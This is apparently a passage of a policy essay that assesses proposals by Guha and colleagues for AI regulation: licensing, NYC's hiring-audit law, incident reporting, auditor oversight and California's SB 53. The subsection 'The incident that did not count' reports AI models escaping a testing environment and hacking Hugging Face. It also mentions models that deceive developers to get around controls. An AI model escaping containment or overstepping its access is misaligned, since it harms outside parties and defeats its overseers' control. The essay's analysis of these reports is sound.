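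The evidence on licensing from other fields is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the occupations it covers, while studies of previously unregulated health professions found that it improved the quality of care. Developing frontier AI models is already expensive, so a license required only for the largest models would exclude few companies that could otherwise compete. Licensing would threaten competition more if smaller models became capable enough to need a license too.

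None of the European, Californian or New York laws requires frontier developers to get a license. They require developers to report and to manage risk instead, so both sides' predictions about licensing remain untested.

### Auditing and New York City's hiring law

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. If a law only prohibits a system from discriminating, two competent auditors can measure different things and reach opposite conclusions. Standards also take time to develop. NIST, the federal standards agency, and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a first standard followed in 1986. The EU AI Act relies on European standards bodies to work out many of its requirements, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

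That delay supports Guha and colleagues' argument, but their own history of accounting complicates it. Companies had used financial audits since the mid-nineteenth century without uniform standards. American standards came only after the 1929 crash, when regulators made audits compulsory for public companies. If regulators had waited for standards before requiring audits, they might have waited much longer.

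The institutional obstacle to auditing is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In a randomized trial in India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they inspected did not pay them directly. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have limited what the auditors examined and let people read the result only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions for its own audit and hired a political strategy firm to lobby for the New York City law that required audits.

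New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a recent "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor." Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An earlier city task force had feared that rules on automated decisions would cover every calculator and Excel document, and the law exempts calculators and spreadsheets.

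The city postponed enforcement twice while it dealt with questions about what an audit should contain, and enforcement began in July 2023. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, using the same ratio as the 80 percent rule. The Article overstates the rule's role when it says the law relies on it to decide whether a tool discriminates. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no passing score. An employer with a very poor result can therefore comply with this law, though it may still be sued for discrimination under another law.

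The rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The city lets an auditor leave out some historical data if the published results disclose the omission.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large check on compliance with the law, 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The study could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall within its scope. An employer that publishes nothing may not use a covered tool, may have concluded that the law does not apply to it, or may be ignoring the law. An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to interpret the law narrowly.

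The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who get no notice have little reason to suspect that software rejected them. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

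New York's experience supports the general warning by Guha and co-authors, though not quite for the reasons they stressed. They wrote mostly about missing standards and compromised auditors, which matter only once an audit takes place, and most of the employers in the 2024 study had published no audit. The city could address this larger failure without any advance in computer science by requiring employers to declare whether they use such tools and checking their answers. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

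The published audits have not helped applicants much either. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers "can't be expected to find or make use of" them. So the law also fails the authors' test for useful disclosure. An applicant who does find a bad result can do little except decide not to apply.

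The authors expect audits to have the side effect of burdening small companies most. New York puts the burden on the employer even when a vendor built the tool and knows far more about how it works.

### Technical staff and a new agency

All four proposals need officials who understand AI, and the government had few. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022, according to figures Guha and colleagues cite. This is a narrow measure, because most of the checking of filings and supervising of auditors does not need a doctorate. The shortage is clearer in their footnotes, where they report that the Justice Department's program on civil rights and AI listed one attorney and that the department had asked for 24 full-time staff.

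The authors suggested a central office of AI experts to help other agencies, and compared it to the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House. In January 2025 President Trump turned that team into the US DOGE Service, the base for a cost-cutting campaign, and his administration soon closed 18F, another in-house technology group. In December 2025 the administration announced a US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Private salaries are therefore only part of the problem, because a new administration can dismantle a technical team much faster than anyone can build one.

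Guha and colleagues oppose one popular response, creating a single new agency for AI. At least eight federal agencies already regulate some use of AI, including the FDA for medical devices and the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars. A new agency would have to take over their powers or coordinate with them, and it would compete with them for scarce staff. In the Brief, Guha and colleagues cite the Department of Homeland Security, which brought many agencies together after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of its former officials say it hindered the coordination it was meant to improve.

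This is a good argument against moving existing powers into one place. It is less persuasive against creating a body to regulate the models themselves, because the eight agencies mostly regulate particular uses, and a developer can finish training a dangerous model before anyone uses it for those purposes. The authors concede that no single agency has authority over all AI systems, and that separate registries would make broad trends harder to see. In the European Union, the AI Office, set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most of the systems that companies build for particular uses.

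## What the authors recommend, the objections and later law

Guha and colleagues would start by finding out what is going wrong, rather than by creating a single AI agency. The companies that build AI often learn of a new danger first, and the government has no reliable way to hear about it or to check what it hears. The authors write in the Brief that misaligned regulation is "almost assured" without better information. They recommend a system for reporting harms, government oversight of private auditors, more power for the agencies that already regulate AI, and open decisions by lawmakers about trade-offs.

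### Reporting harms

The authors call the reporting system adverse event reporting, a term from medicine, and would make it partly compulsory and partly voluntary. Reports would cover anything from a medical system giving a wrong diagnosis to a model generating a biological pathogen. American regulators already collect similar reports on drugs, aircraft and cyberattacks.

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software begins to miss tumors after an update. The developer reports the failure to whichever agency runs the reporting system, and that agency passes the report to the FDA. Officials use a simple register of models to find other products that may have the same fault. If no agency regulated this use of the software, the agency that received the report would record the gap in regulation, and Congress would have a concrete reason to fill it.

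This arrangement is appealing because nobody has to predict the harm. A licensing office must decide in advance what to test for, while a reporting office can look for patterns in past failures. But reporting does little to prevent a first catastrophe unless companies also report near misses.

Guha and colleagues say that reporting needs few technical or institutional resources. Six of the eleven authors later contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which includes evidence that makes reporting look harder. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal system for mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger. They also cite evidence that people often ignore reporting duties, for example after bad reactions to vaccines.

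Someone also has to define an adverse event. If the definition is too broad, officials will get more trivial reports than they can handle, and if it is too narrow, they will miss important ones. The Article suggests borrowing from existing systems, but these offer limited help with AI. A drug regulator can check whether a patient fell ill, but a model that deceives its testers may not have harmed anyone yet. Neither the Brief nor the Article settles which systems the duty would cover or which agency would run it. That agency would need some of the same experts whose scarcity the authors cite as an argument against licensing.

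Companies may also avoid learning about problems they would have to report. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Confidentiality can help. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so that people can admit a mistake without telling their regulator directly. But confidentiality also keeps the public from learning about the harm, so adverse event reporting has its own value conflict between getting companies to report and informing the public.

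### A board to oversee auditors

The second recommendation is that private firms audit AI systems under government supervision. Guha and colleagues doubt that a federal agency could audit so many systems itself, but they also doubt that auditors would be independent if companies chose them freely.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a five-member nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Accounting firms must register with the board before doing certain kinds of audit. The board sets the standards for those audits and inspects a selection of each firm's work. In 2022 it reviewed more than 800 audits.

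Guha and colleagues cite research finding that these inspections improved audits in the United States and abroad. Yet the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022, the second rise in a row. Some critics conclude that the board is too lenient, while accounting firms complain that it punishes technicalities. The 40 percent figure describes the auditors' work, not the accuracy of companies' accounts, and it depends on which audits the inspectors choose. It cannot show how bad audits would be without the board, but it does suggest that twenty years of inspection have not made reliable audits routine, even in a profession with settled standards.

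AI auditors have no such standards, and auditors can be inconsistent even when rules exist. In one study the Article cites, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. More training and peer review made the inspectors more consistent, and an AI audit board could use the same methods.

Other parts of the model are harder to copy. The PCAOB answers to the SEC, which has power over every public company, and AI has no equivalent agency. An oversight board does not by itself change who pays the auditor, so the authors suggest paying auditors from a common pool and restricting their sale of other services to the companies they audit. The board would also be a new institution that needs experts, which is part of the authors' case against a new AI agency. However, the board's narrower job would cause fewer disputes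 over authority than a new agency would.

### Existing agencies and open trade-offs

The third recommendation, to strengthen existing agencies, follows from the case against a new AI agency. The fourth is that Congress should settle political questions itself, including whether to restrict foundation models or keep their development open to many people. A law that requires AI to be "fair" without choosing a measure of fairness leaves that political choice to companies, standards bodies or officials, who may treat it as a technical one.

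This is the least practical of the four recommendations, as the authors partly admit. They warn that if Congress tries to settle the details, disagreement may keep it from passing anything, as happened for a decade with general privacy legislation.

The authors favor open models. They fear that heavy regulation would leave AI to a few large companies, and they point to computer security, where one project that scans open-source software has found more than 30,000 problems. They concede that open models may help people with bad intentions and that some controls may be justified. However, they do not address a difference that limits the comparison with software. A programmer can fix a flaw in open software and send out an update, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

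### Objections

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence can delay the rules that would produce it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries put off regulation for years by calling for more research. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their products. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company worked on the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

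One target of Casper and colleagues' criticism is a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Ho and Liang wrote with fourteen others. They find its proposed milestones too vague and object that it did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its authors, including Liang. A note that several authors had unlisted affiliations was later added to the article, but it did not name them. Casper and colleagues do not discuss the Brief or the Article.

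They distinguish rules that limit what developers can do from rules about how developers work and what they must document. Uncertainty may be a good reason to delay banning a kind of model, but it is a poor reason to delay requiring registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports, because those would reduce the uncertainty. Guha and colleagues recommend versions of all three, so the objection barely weakens their proposals. It is stronger against anyone who uses the Article's warnings to oppose every bill and ignores its recommendations.

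The two groups do disagree about how much harm a badly aimed registration rule would cause. Casper and colleagues think some unnecessary paperwork is negligible next to the risks of AI. Guha and colleagues worry more about the burden on academics and open-model developers. Casper and colleagues' view is more convincing for a rule that covers only a few very large developers, but Guha and colleagues have the stronger case if the rule covers thousands of small ones.

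Even so, an argument based on feasibility tends to favor inaction. The Article examines at length how four kinds of regulation can fail or cause side effects, but it does not similarly examine the option of not regulating. The best reply is that the authors do not recommend waiting. A government could set up incident reporting while lawmakers argue about licensing, and the authors close the Brief by accepting "a role for reasonable government action."

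Governments may build capacity only after a law gives them the work, as happened with accounting standards and the federal lists of AI uses. The poorly enforced database of clinical trials shows the risk of relying on this. A law that creates a duty should therefore also pay for the staff to carry it out. Anka Reuel and colleagues drew a similar lesson in 2024, when they cited the work of Guha and co-authors in a paper calling for more technical research and talent.

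### The California report

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on AI safety. Cuéllar was one of the report's three leaders, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. Ho and Liang were senior advisers, and Gailmard and Raji belonged to the writing and editing group.

Bommasani and colleagues give advice on reporting that is close to the 2023 Brief's, but more detailed. They would require reports from developers and invite them from users, then share them with agencies that know the field. They would begin with a tightly defined set of harms, review the reports often and let the agency widen the definition. The Brief had suggested covering a much broader range of events from the start.

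Guha and co-authors suggest that developers who test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from compulsory reporting. This idea is doubtful because their main reason for collecting reports is that even good safety policies miss some harms, and testing before release cannot reveal what happens afterward.

Between 2023 and 2025, the authors' focus in outside assessment shifted from auditors hired by companies to independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research on their models. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbor, which would protect people from bans and lawsuits when they test models in the public interest. The California report supports such protection. Independent research avoids the problem of companies paying their own auditors, but the researchers choose what to study, so a model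 could still reach the public without a thorough outside check.

The report had a documented effect on legislation. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments to SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047, as "incorporating additional recommendations" from it. The law's connection to the work from 2023 is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues say their section on reporting builds on a recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which some of them had also written. The overlap in authors and advice does not prove that the Brief or the Article influenced the law, because people who share a view will repeat it in several places.

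### What the laws require

The governor's office announced in September 2025 that Newsom had signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the risk is urgent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. All frontier developers must report, even those with too little revenue to face the law's heavier requirements, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

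Developers and members of the public file reports with Cal OES through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California gave this work to an existing office, as Guha and colleagues would prefer.

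The office can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, and CalMatters (2025) reported that officials may redact the copies legislators see. The public will get an anonymized annual summary, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

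#### The incident that did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why. In one of the National Law Review's two examples, developers lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured. In the other, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody does not fit the first example and may not fit the second. The law also counts an event as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

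This is a regulatory mismatch in one of the authors' own remedies. Lawmakers wanted early evidence about dangerous models, but they defined incidents so narrowly that a model could escape and attack another company without anyone having to report it. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a narrow start, but with frequent review. The case is a good argument for counting near misses from the beginning.

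OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). An existing office could therefore act on an event that the new reporting rule had missed, but only after the event was known.

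#### Audits and the next round of rules

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standards for doing so. That leaves many trade-offs to companies, which Guha and co-authors warned against in their fourth recommendation. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar helped write that report while at the Carnegie Endowment and has since moved to Anthropic, one of the companies such laws regulate.

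California has moved closer to the second recommendation with two newer laws, which the governor's office described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The registry and standards resemble the PCAOB's. According to the accounting research, the board's inspections improved audits, so much of the laws' effect will depend on whether California checks the auditors' work.

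In November 2026 a state agency recommended going further. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and widen incident reporting, and it could order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The agency's expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, Cuéllar's co-author on the 2023 registry proposal. The agency's recommendations are not law. The governor's office justified them by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but that phrase is a politician's summary rather than a count from the reporting system.

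#### New York, Europe and Washington

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, so New York, too, builds on an existing agency.

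The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These include major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, so an event can qualify without an injury. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, Casper and colleagues found that the EU fully required incident reporting but only partially required independent risk assessment. They found neither requirement at the federal level in the United States.

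Federal policy still relies mainly on AI companies to regulate themselves. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Duball reported that by October 2026 developers were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had set out. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers at the same time. An investigation can force a company to hand over information about a suspected problem, but officials would still need the routine reports that Guha and colleagues wanted in order to learn about problems they do not yet suspect.
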